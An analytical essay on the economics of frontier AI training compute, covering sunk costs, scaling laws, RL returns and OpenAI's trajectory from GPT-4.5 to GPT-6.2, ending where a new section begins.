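Developers can reuse a disappointing model as the starting point for a better one, which saves at most the compute used to train the old model. If the next run is ten times larger, the saving is at most a tenth of its compute, and usually less, because researchers often want to change the size or design of the network.

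The old model can also be used to train smaller ones, a process called distillation. Meta trained Llama 4 Behemoth on 32,000 H100s, in the largest training run it disclosed in 2025. It never released Behemoth, but it had already used it to train the smaller Llama 4 models that it did release. Distillation recovers some of the money by making an existing level of capability cheap. It does less to close the capability gap, because a model that only imitates another tends to end up somewhat worse.

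Data is easier to carry over. A developer that has paid to generate training text, or to build and check a set of RL tasks, can reuse them for the price of storage. But their value falls as models improve, since a new model learns nothing from a task it always solves.

Knowledge may be the most valuable thing left behind, since most R&D compute goes into experiments and other work before the final run. Anthropic has a team devoted to accumulating such knowledge. Its leader, Ted Moskovitz, described its job in Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* as working out "how to turn compute into smarter models", which includes reducing uncertainty before the company commits the compute. A large run that disappoints also provides a measurement of how a method behaves at that size, which small experiments can't.

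Rivals get much of this benefit too. Pilz and colleagues collect examples of how fast the price of repeating an achievement falls. Training a program to classify images with 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Two years after GPT-3, the company Mosaic reported that it could match the model for a tenth of the cost. Some of these savings came from cheaper chips, but much came from better methods, which spread through publications, rumour and departing staff.

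Followers sometimes take knowledge directly from a leader's models. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. If this lets followers skip experiments, final runs should make up a larger share of their R&D spending than of a leader's. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai does not, so the evidence is inconclusive. Which company uses the knowledge makes little difference to the arrival of human-level AI. It matters more to the company that paid for the knowledge, which may become less willing to fund further research.

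### Moving compute into one large run

A developer can enlarge its biggest training run without buying more chips by taking compute away from experiments and from serving users. Final runs accounted for about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. Raising that share to half would give final runs roughly five times as much compute, but would cut the compute for other research by nearly half.

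Anthropic's models show that a training run can be small relative to the existing stock of compute. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that the largest Claude models may have used more.

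At the end of 2025, Anthropic had access to chips equivalent to about 1.19 million H100s. At 25 percent utilisation, they could have completed a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in four days. No company would or could use all its chips for one run, since they are of several kinds and in many places. But Epoch AI estimates that one Indiana campus, built by Amazon for Anthropic, held the equivalent of 470,000 H100s. A three-month run there could have used about 9 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

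Companies built up this reserve of compute by continuing to buy and rent chips while their largest runs stopped growing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute stock grew about 17-fold from the end of 2023 to the end of 2025. Epoch AI had warned that training compute could "come back with a vengeance" because of this buildup, and OpenAI returned to larger pretraining in 2026.

However, taking compute from experiments slows the search for better algorithms, and taking it from users reduces revenue. A developer that has raised the share of its compute used for its largest training run from a twentieth to a half has gained a factor of ten, and further reallocation can at most double the run again. After that, its largest run can grow only as fast as its total compute.

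### The leading developers' share of world compute

The same reasoning applies to the world's chips. A developer can grow faster than world supply for as long as it can take chips from other users. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chips equivalent to about 16 million H100s were in operation at the end of 2025. Combined with Epoch AI's later estimates for each developer, that gives these shares:

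| Developer | H100 equivalents, end of 2025 | 90 percent range | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

Together the five used about 38 percent, and the rest went to recommendation systems, smaller developers, open-weight models and many other uses. The five's share would be about half if chips take six months to go from sale to operation instead of three, which would put the world total at 12 million. Most of the hardware did not belong directly to any of these developers. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI, so if a model fails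 at OpenAI or Anthropic, the company that owns the chips can offer them to someone else.

This headroom could run out quickly. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 percent of world compute and quadruple their stock every year while the world's stock triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80 percent within five. Well before reaching that share, they would have to outbid increasingly profitable users. Epoch AI already considers the two companies the most likely cause of a roughly 30 percent rise in chip rental prices in 2026.

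Once the leading developers hold most of the chips, their compute can grow only as fast as the world makes more chips. Continuing to quadruple it each year would then require worldwide AI investment to more than double annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI greatly accelerates economic growth.

The one-off gains are still large. A developer that doubled its share of world compute and devoted five times as large a fraction of its own stock to its biggest run would make that run ten times larger. Hardware growth of 1.4-fold a year would take almost seven years to produce the same increase. A forecast that counts only new spending will therefore predict the slowdown too early, and one that extends the recent growth of training runs will miss it.

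### When another run is worth its cost

For a developer deciding whether to try again, the economic rule is that only future costs and benefits count. If p is the chance that the next run succeeds, V the value of success, c the cash still to pay and o the opportunity cost of the chips, the run is worthwhile when

p × V > c + o

Past spending matters here only if it has lowered c, by providing chips that the developer need not buy again.

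Suppose a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would cost $225 million at market rents, and success would be worth $5 billion. A developer that has to rent the chips should go ahead if the chance of success is above 4.5 percent. A developer that has already paid for the chips, and can't use them for anything else, sell them or rent them out, should go ahead at almost any chance of success. A contract that the developer cannot cancel has the same effect. Heavy past spending can therefore lead to more attempts, including some so unlikely to succeed that nobody would have financed them from scratch.

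Chips a developer already owns make another training run cheap only if they have no more valuable use. SpaceX had already paid for Colossus 1, its data centre in Memphis, so more training there would have cost it little cash. It instead rented all of Colossus 1 and part of a second site to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. Using that capacity for a three-month run of its own would have meant giving up $3.75 billion in rent. Past spending also makes only repeat attempts at a similar scale cheap. A system ten times larger needs mostly new chips, and the developer has to justify buying those at full price.

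A developer deciding whether to try again should ignore the cost of a failed run but treat its result as evidence. If the run shows that a method has stopped working at large scale, the probability of success, p, falls, and the developer may be right to give up even though it has already paid for its chips.

### Escalation of commitment

People often let sunk costs influence their decisions. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) asked students to imagine running a company that had put $10 million into a plane that radar could not detect. With the project 90 percent complete, a rival started selling a better plane. 85 percent of the students would have spent the remaining money to finish. Another group was told nothing about earlier investment, and only 17 percent of them would have spent the last $1 million of a research budget on the same inferior plane.

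Arkes and Blumer also tested real behaviour by giving randomly chosen buyers of theatre season tickets a discount. In the first half of the season, those who had paid full price went to more plays than those who got the discount, though all had the same tickets. The difference disappeared in the second half, which suggests that the effect of past spending fades.

Sunk costs influence people more when they made the original decision themselves. In an experiment by Staw (1976), business students divided research money between two parts of a company. Students whose own earlier choice had turned out badly gave that part about $13 million of the next $20 million, while those who had inherited the bad choice gave it about $9 million. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment. If AI executives behave the same way, a costly disappointment could lead them to spend more on the same approach,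 which would keep compute growing for a while but might delay the search for a better one.

Sunk costs don't always make people keep spending. Garland, Sandefur and Rogers (1990) asked petroleum geologists whether to keep drilling after a series of dry wells. The more dry wells there had been, the less willing the geologists were to pay for another, and the less likely they thought they were to find oil. A disappointing training run is more like a dry well than an unfinished project, because it is complete and its result is easy to measure.

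AI developers have behaved more like the geologists in their decisions about single models. Meta shelved Behemoth despite its cost, and SpaceX rented out chips it had bought for its own models. OpenAI spent part of its 2024 research budget on models it never released. Nobody has tested whether these companies would have decided differently if they had spent less beforehand, and the public record probably omits runs that a company continued for too long.

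Whole programmes are harder to judge. In the same year that it gave up on releasing Behemoth, Meta spent about $15 billion on a deal that brought in the head of the data company Scale AI, and promised its AI laboratory "industry-leading levels of compute". That could be escalation, or a reasonable bet that new people would make better use of the chips. If the new team also disappoints, Meta's response should help show which it was, because an executive following the economic rule would by then have lowered p, while one who was escalating would raise the budget again.

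## How much capability each tenfold increase in compute buys

The worked example with two modest systems assumed a capability gap of 10,000. Whether the real gap is nearer 100 or 10 billion depends on how much more a model can do with ten times the compute. Researchers can estimate this quite precisely for pretraining loss, but only roughly for any ability that customers would pay for.

### Scaling laws

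In pretraining, a model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Pretraining loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2.0 represents about as much uncertainty as a choice among e<sup>2.0</sup> ≈ 7.4 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 1.8 about as much as a choice among 6.0.

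A scaling law is a formula that relates loss to compute, model size or data. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found a strikingly simple one, which held while compute grew by eight orders of magnitude:

L = (C<sub>0</sub> ÷ C)<sup>0.050</sup>

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, and C<sub>0</sub> is a constant. Increasing compute tenfold multiplies the loss by 10<sup>−0.05</sup> = 0.89, an 11 percent cut. Halving the loss takes about a million (2<sup>20</sup>) times as much compute.

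This law can't hold forever, because it would eventually bring the loss to zero, and nobody can predict text perfectly. Later formulas therefore add a floor. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use this one:

L = 1.7 + 1070 × C<sup>−0.155</sup>

The loss has a floor of 1.7, and more compute can reduce only the part above it. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts this reducible part by 30 percent, so halving it takes about 90 times as much compute.

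The exponents 0.05 and 0.155 look contradictory, but over the range that researchers have tested they describe much the same curve. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys the literature and finds that nearly all studies get about 0.05 when they leave out the floor, including when they refit data that gives about 0.15 with one. The two formulas separate at large scale. With a floor, each tenfold increase removes a shrinking share of the whole loss:

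| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss | Reducible part | Cut in whole loss from the next tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>20</sup> | 2.55 | 0.85 | 10% |
| 10<sup>22</sup> | 2.12 | 0.42 | 5.9% |
| 10<sup>24</sup> | 1.90 | 0.20 | 3.2% |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | 1.80 | 0.10 | 1.7% |

The bottom row extrapolates far beyond the experiments used to fit the formula. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) cautions that an exponent describes one family of models over the range that researchers fitted. Still, such extrapolations have worked before. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on its own code from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

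### The balance of model size and data

Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. A developer with ten times the compute can increase either or both. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of the increase for a larger model, with 5.5 times the weights and only 1.8 times the tokens.

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and training data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for a tenfold increase in compute. They attributed the earlier advice to favour model size partly to Kaplan and colleagues' use of the same schedule for adjusting the weights in every run, whatever its length, which made training on less text look worse than it was. Many of Kaplan and colleagues' models were also very small.

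Hoffmann and colleagues tested the new rule by training a model, Chinchilla, with the same compute budget as Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion weights trained on 300 billion tokens of text. Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It scored 67.5 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, more than 7 points above Gopher, and its smaller size made it cheaper to use. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per weight, whereas *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts GPT-3 and Gopher at only one or two.

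The correction was algorithmic progress, but it also greatly increased the amount of text needed. If compute grows 2,000-fold, as Nesov projected for 2022 to 2028, training would need about 8 times as much text under the 2020 rule and about 45 times as much under the 2022 rule.

### The supply of text

Many recent models need even more text because they are sparse. A sparse model has many blocks of weights but uses only a few of them for each token. Compute per token depends only on the active weights, so a developer can train a much larger model with the same compute, but setting the extra weights takes more text. Nesov's rough figures for the best ratio are 40 tokens per weight for an ordinary dense model, 120 per active weight if one weight in eight is active, and 240 if one in 32 is.

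For a ratio r, the text required is √(r × C ÷ 6). Applied to the systems in Nesov's projection, that gives these amounts, in trillions of tokens:

| Pretraining run | Dense | One in 8 active | One in 32 active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP (2024) | 45 | 77 | 110 |
| 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP (2026) | 163 | 283 | 400 |
| 5 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP (2028) | 577 | 1,000 | 1,414 |

Nesov expects training runs of about 10<sup>27</sup> to 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP to exhaust the supply of natural text. At 120 tokens per active weight, such runs would need 140 to 450 trillion tokens. A run that used all of a 2026 system would already be within that range, and one that used all of a 2028 system would be well past it.

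Running out of text would not stop progress at once. Hoffmann and colleagues model loss as a floor plus two terms, one that shrinks as the model grows and one that shrinks as the text grows:

L = floor + u ÷ N<sup>α</sup> + v ÷ D<sup>β</sup>

Their fit implies that the text term makes up about 54 percent of the reducible loss when model size and the amount of text are best balanced. A developer with no more text can still shrink the other 46 percent by enlarging the model. If text and model grow together, each of three tenfold increases in compute cuts the remaining reducible loss by 30 percent. If the text stays fixed, the cuts are about 25, 15 and 8 percent.

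Developers can postpone a shortage of text by reusing it, generating more with older models, or adding images and video. They can also put more of their compute into RL, which needs practice tasks instead of existing text. The returns to RL therefore matter more as text gets scarce.

### Loss and usefulness

Nobody buys a lower loss. Customers buy finished work, and the relation between the two can go either way.

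As compute grows, a model's error rate can improve by smaller and smaller amounts while the length of job it can finish grows by larger and larger ones. Suppose a single mistake ruins a job and, purely for illustration, that the chance of a mistake at each step falls by 30 percent with every tenfold increase in compute, just as the reducible loss does. Over three tenfold increases, that chance falls from 1 percent to 0.7, 0.49 and then 0.34 percent. The length of job that the model finishes half the time rises from 69 steps to 99, 141 and then 202.

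Average loss can also barely change when a model learns an important skill. Gundlach and colleagues point out that this happens with addition, because very few tokens in ordinary text depend on arithmetic. Conversely, if a model is trained on more and more football reports, its loss on them will keep falling long after the improvement stops being useful to anyone.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has a reliable scale. To tell whether progress is speeding up, we need a scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, just as each degree Celsius means the same change in temperature. Test scores don't have such units, since a pupil who gets six sums right isn't 50 percent better at mathematics than one who gets four. Time horizons have real units, but Lewis shows that they give odd results too. If they measured capability directly,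 the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

Benchmark scores can fairly safely show which of two models is more capable, but how large the gap looks depends on the units of the axis. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* advises readers to check those units before taking a benchmark's curve seriously, and suggests using real quantities, such as what people are willing to pay. These are better measures for an investor, though they become available late.

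### Tenfold increases on a common scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score, using the method described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The method gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and assumes that a model's score rises roughly in line with its capability until the benchmark becomes too easy. Lewis's objection also applies here, because this assumption determines how large each step looks.

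Meta's Llama models allow a rough check on how much capability increases with compute. Within each generation, Meta trained the different sizes on about the same amount of text, so compute is proportional to size. In Epoch AI's table of scores, Llama 2 has 94.5 points with 7 billion weights and 113.6 with 70 billion, a gain of 19 points from ten times the compute. Llama 3.1 gains almost 10 points between 8 billion and 70 billion weights, and fewer than 3 between 70 billion and 405 billion, which is nearly a sixfold increase in compute.

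This looks like diminishing returns, but the scores are noisy. The 34-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 scores slightly lower than the 13-billion-parameter one, and the uncertainty range for the largest Llama 3.1 model is 16 points wide.

Better methods have produced gains of similar size with little extra training compute. Chinchilla scores 7 points higher than Gopher, which used the same amount of training compute. OpenAI's o1 scores 14 points higher than the first version of GPT-4o, although it takes much longer to answer each question.

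### When a big spender's lead peaks

If each tenfold increase in compute removes less loss than the one before, a company that keeps raising its budget may eventually gain little over one that doesn't. Gundlach and colleagues model this with two developers. The "meek" developer spends $1,000 on training every year, enough for about 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP at the start. The big spender starts with the same budget and multiplies it by 3.57 each year. For both, hardware improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms improve 2.8-fold. Both train on the same kind of text, and loss follows the formula with the floor of 1.7.

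At first the big spender pulls ahead. Later both approach the floor and the gap in loss closes. With s, p and a again standing for the yearly growth of spending, price-performance and algorithmic efficiency, and α now for the exponent of compute, the gap is widest after

t = ln[ ln(s × p × a) ÷ ln(p × a) ] ÷ (α × ln s)

years. With α = 0.155 that is about 3.3 years, when the big spender's budget is 70 times the meek one's and the gap is 0.20. After ten years the big spender is paying about $336 million a run and the gap has shrunk to 0.09. With an exponent close to the one from 2020, Gundlach and colleagues put the peak at about ten years.

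This result depends on measuring the lead by subtraction, because the ratio between the two models' reducible losses never peaks. After ten years the meek model has 7 times as much reducible loss as the big spender's model, and the ratio keeps growing by 22 percent a year. If mistakes on long jobs fell in proportion to reducible loss, the big spender's model could handle jobs 7 times as long, and its advantage would still be growing.

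The evidence from real models is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens were catching up with the best models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. When they compared models by size instead, as a crude stand-in for training compute, the gap stayed constant or grew.

They also describe when the model would fail. It assumes that developers all aim to predict the same body of human text, but reinforcement learning and machine-written training data change what an AI system learns and can take it beyond imitating people. Competition is another exception, because a slightly better player can win most of the games. The model is most convincing for chatbots that answer ordinary questions, where cheap systems may soon be good enough, and least convincing for the work that would close the capability gap.

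### How well RL scales

Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares two ways of using compute on a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. The developer can train the model with more reinforcement learning or let it think longer on each question.

Ord's main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1. They show o1's score on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, as compute grows about a hundredfold. Thinking a hundred times longer raised the score from roughly 20 to 80 percent. A hundred times as much RL raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent, roughly half as many points. Going from 20 to 80 percent would therefore take another hundredfold increase in RL compute, or 10,000-fold in all. The curve for o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model, is roughly consistent with this, rising from 26 to 88 percent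 over a 10,000-fold increase.

Scaling up reinforcement learning (RL) was still worthwhile at first because it used so little compute. If RL takes 1 percent as much compute as pretraining, then ten times as much RL raises total training compute by only 9 percent. Once RL takes as much as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and later ones by almost ten. Judging by a chart from xAI, its Grok 4 model had reached this point in July 2025. Ord concludes that most further gains from reasoning models will require longer thinking, which adds to the cost of every question.

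RL takes so much compute partly because it gives a model little to learn from. In pretraining, a model can learn from every token, but in RL it may write more than 10,000 tokens and then get feedback only on whether the answer was right, which is at most one bit of information, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* explains.

A constant handicap of this kind would increase the compute RL needs at every scale without flattening its curve. The curve flattens if answers get longer during training. In the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, answers grew fairly steadily from about 500 tokens to 9,000. If the compute needed for each round of training grows in proportion to the number of rounds before it, a hundred times the compute allows only ten times as many rounds.

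Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of Ord's argument but doubts his figure of a 10,000-fold increase in compute. Ord read the slopes from a few points on charts whose compute axes have no numbers. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient while it was such a small part of the cost. In one later experiment, at much smaller scale, a better RL method had more than twice the slope of a standard one. Because the compute axis is logarithmic, doubling the slope halves the number of tenfold increases needed for the same gain, from four to two, so the 10,000-fold increase becomes 100-fold.

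Epoch AI also argues that the cost of long thinking is temporary, because the price of reaching a given capability falls by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 each year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 matched that score with 5 million tokens, at about a third of the cost. RL also lets models do some tasks that they couldn't do before with any amount of thinking.

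Straight lines are only an approximation in any case. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits an S-curve, in which the score R rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off at a ceiling:

R = R<sub>0</sub> + (ceiling − R<sub>0</sub>) ÷ (1 + (C<sub>mid</sub> ÷ C)<sup>B</sup>)

R<sub>0</sub> is the starting score, C<sub>mid</sub> is the compute at which the score is halfway to the ceiling, and B is the steepness of the curve. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that both this curve and a straight line fit existing results very well. Their predictions for new runs are reliable up to about twice the compute in mathematics, and less reliable in coding and planning. A forecast over a 10,000-fold increase in compute is therefore a guess. Ord's point about the small starting base is much firmer, because it depends only on arithmetic.

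### The acceleration since 2024

Progress has sped up on most of the measures that go back far enough to tell, whereas one would expect it to slow if additional compute were adding less and less capability. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. Growth in time horizons sped up by 40 percent in October 2024.

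Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this more carefully. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data for each of four measures and checked which best predicted the later data. For the ECI, time horizons and a combined mathematics index, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

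The fourth measure, built from a set of machine-learning problems called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not trained for. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so the test could easily have missed a change.

Lewis suggests that a change in benchmarks could explain the apparent acceleration in the other three. Many new benchmarks appeared in 2024, and they separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than the old ones did, so steady progress would look faster once models reached the newer tests. WeirdML is a single benchmark and would not have this distortion, which fits Lewis's explanation, though Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive.

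Even if the acceleration is real, it may be narrow. Epoch AI notes that the three measures concentrate on mathematics and programming, where RL works best. The acceleration also doesn't refute the scaling laws, since it came with RL and longer thinking rather than a sudden improvement in the returns to pretraining. Developers moved to a new scaling curve when further gains on it still took little compute. Closing the capability gap depends more on how often they can do this again than on the exponent of any one curve.

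### What one modest result implies about the next tenfold

An investor who has paid for a modest system can predict a larger model's loss more easily than anything else about it. If the modest system's loss fell on the curve extrapolated from smaller runs, ten times the compute should cut the reducible loss by about 30 percent, provided there is enough text. If its loss was well above the curve, something probably went wrong with the data or the training, and a larger run could repeat the mistake at ten times the price.

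Usefulness is much harder to predict from one result. Suppose the system completes 30 percent of some set of valuable tasks. Two S-curves with the same steepness, B = 0.6, and a starting score of zero both pass through that point:

| Compute | Ceiling of 90% | Ceiling of 35% |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the present run | 10% | 21% |
| The present run | 30% | 30% |
| Ten times the present run | 60% | 34% |

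An investor would gladly fund the next run if the score is still climbing steeply with compute, and should refuse if it no longer is, but the present system looks the same in both cases. Training a smaller model by the same method, at a tenth of the cost of the finished run, lets the investor distinguish them. The worse the smaller model does, the more promising the next tenfold increase is, because a large gap between the two models means that the score is still climbing steeply. Two points can't establish the shape of the whole curve, but they are much more informative than one.

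The investor can also wait. At the rates Gundlach and colleagues assume, hardware and algorithms together improve 3.92-fold a year, so a developer with a fixed budget gets ten times the effective compute in about 20 months. Raising the cost of a run from $500 million to $5 billion gets the same improvement 20 months sooner. The extra $4.5 billion comes to $225 million for each month of head start, which the investor recovers only if the better model earns at least that much more per month than the present one.

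## What happened after a costly model disappointed: OpenAI from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, after what was very likely its largest pretraining run until then, and most observers were disappointed. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You of Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at programming than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model. OpenAI had probably hoped to call the model GPT-5. Headlines had been announcing the end of scaling since the previous autumn, and GPT-4.5 seemed to confirm this.

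The following 21 months are the best-documented case of how a developer responds when an expensive model disappoints. OpenAI gave its next major model less training compute, shifted its effort to RL, and later returned to pretraining with much better results.

### Why OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5

Before GPT-5, each whole-numbered GPT used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before, but GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to the high returns on post-training, which is everything a developer does to a model after pretraining, including RL.

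Until about September 2024, most language models got 100 times as much pretraining as post-training. Then researchers worked out how to train reasoning models, and tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. Epoch AI estimates that the new methods let a developer cut pretraining roughly tenfold and still get the same performance. If the old recipe cost $200 million for pretraining and $2 million for post-training, the new one cost $20 million and $2 million. (These are round numbers for illustration. Epoch AI's actual guess for GPT-4.5 is a little under $500 million, and the tenfold saving comes from limited data and varies by benchmark.)

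This explains how OpenAI could beat GPT-4.5 cheaply, but not why it didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself and get something better still. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI lacked the time. In RL the model has to attempt every practice task, so experiments on a large model are slow and expensive. Good tasks also take a while to design. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were consistently better at programming, and some people had been expecting a GPT-5 since November 2023. OpenAI therefore did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model and released that.

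OpenAI was also short of chips. A GPT-5 that followed the old pattern would have needed about 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP of pretraining. By You's estimate, OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and the run would have used about half of them for three months. He told Transformer that this would have been "pretty irresponsible", since OpenAI needed the same chips to serve users and run experiments. At $2 per chip-hour and 25 percent utilisation, 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP costs about $2.2 billion, roughly a quarter of the $9 billion OpenAI was expected to spend on R&D compute in 2025.

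The old pattern couldn't have lasted much longer anyway. To release a model 100 times larger every two years, a company has to expand its computing capacity tenfold each year. Even if it releases one every three years, capacity has to grow almost fivefold each year.

GPT-5's smaller final training run is poor evidence that past losses hold a developer back. OpenAI's R&D compute spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, the year GPT-4.5 disappointed. Epoch AI thinks the total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5.

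xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, offers a rough idea of what would have happened if OpenAI had pressed on. Its Grok 4, released in July 2025 at an estimated training cost of $500 million, had more pretraining than any earlier model, according to Transformer, yet it was not clearly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn, whose 2022 forecast of a compute slowdown came too early, said that xAI had "tried to brute force their way to a result". The comparison is imperfect, because xAI may simply have had worse algorithms.

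RL could replace larger pretraining runs only for a while. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute grows tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would go from 1 percent of pretraining compute to matching it in eight months, and further increases would no longer be cheap. In September 2025, Epoch AI therefore predicted that this growth could not last much more than another year, and that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

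### The losses OpenAI published

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's pretraining losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). OpenAI measured the loss, reported as log-perplexity, on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. Pachocki argues that developers should use this measure to compare their models and agree on shared safety standards, and accepts that the figures will help OpenAI's competitors.

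The table gives the main values from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts each value into the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model assigned to the correct next token.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| First model with groundbreaking results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
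| Range where Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

Apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's models made very little progress on this measure for almost three years after GPT-4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning. The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3 and was far lower by GPT-6.2. An unreleased internal model has an even lower loss.

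GPT-4.5 looks much better when judged by its loss. That loss was about the same as that of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI announced in *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) in April 2026. As a predictor of text, GPT-4.5 was more than a year ahead of most of OpenAI's releases. It disappointed people because RL had meanwhile made smaller models better at the work people wanted done. An investor who judged GPT-4.5 only as a product might have concluded that larger pretraining runs had stopped working, but its loss was evidence that they still worked.

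The investor could not have learned from it whether the improvement was worth the price. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, but OpenAI did not publish the training compute for each model. Without those figures, outsiders can't separate the effect of larger runs from that of better methods.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 OpenAI models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a factor of four to ten, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll,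 2026), a Swedish summary of METR's work.

The factor of seven needs some care because the slow line averages one quick drop and a long plateau. At 0.022 a year, the loss falls by about 0.07 between late 2022 and February 2026, but it had already fallen by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Progress in 2026 is far faster than during the plateau, though not extraordinary next to the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, since nine months at the new rate lower the loss by about 0.12.

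### Delayed scaling

The plateau may explain the sudden improvement. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the commenter gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its research ideas and chips accumulated, and that it could use them all at once after fixing the problems. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, similarly described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. GPT-6.2 came about five or six months after Spud. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three or four months, so there was time for a few overlapping runs, each larger than the last.

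gw does not claim that this is definitely what happened, only that other explanations should have to beat it. A rough calculation supports the idea. Under the 2020 scaling law, in which loss falls with compute to the power 0.050, going from 0.91 to 0.76 takes

(0.91 ÷ 0.76)<sup>20</sup> ≈ 37

times as much effective compute. GPT-4's pretraining took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, so with GPT-4's algorithms the lower loss would require about 7 × 10<sup>26</sup>. By Nesov's estimate, a training system of the size of Stargate Abilene can perform 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> in a single run. Larger runs could therefore have produced the whole improvement, even without better methods. The exponent comes from ordinary text rather than OpenAI's code, and a floor under the loss would raise the requirement, but there is a good deal of room for error.

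The 17-fold growth of OpenAI's compute stock by the end of 2025 also fits, because the loss that most of its base models reached hardly changed over that period.

### Help from AI in research

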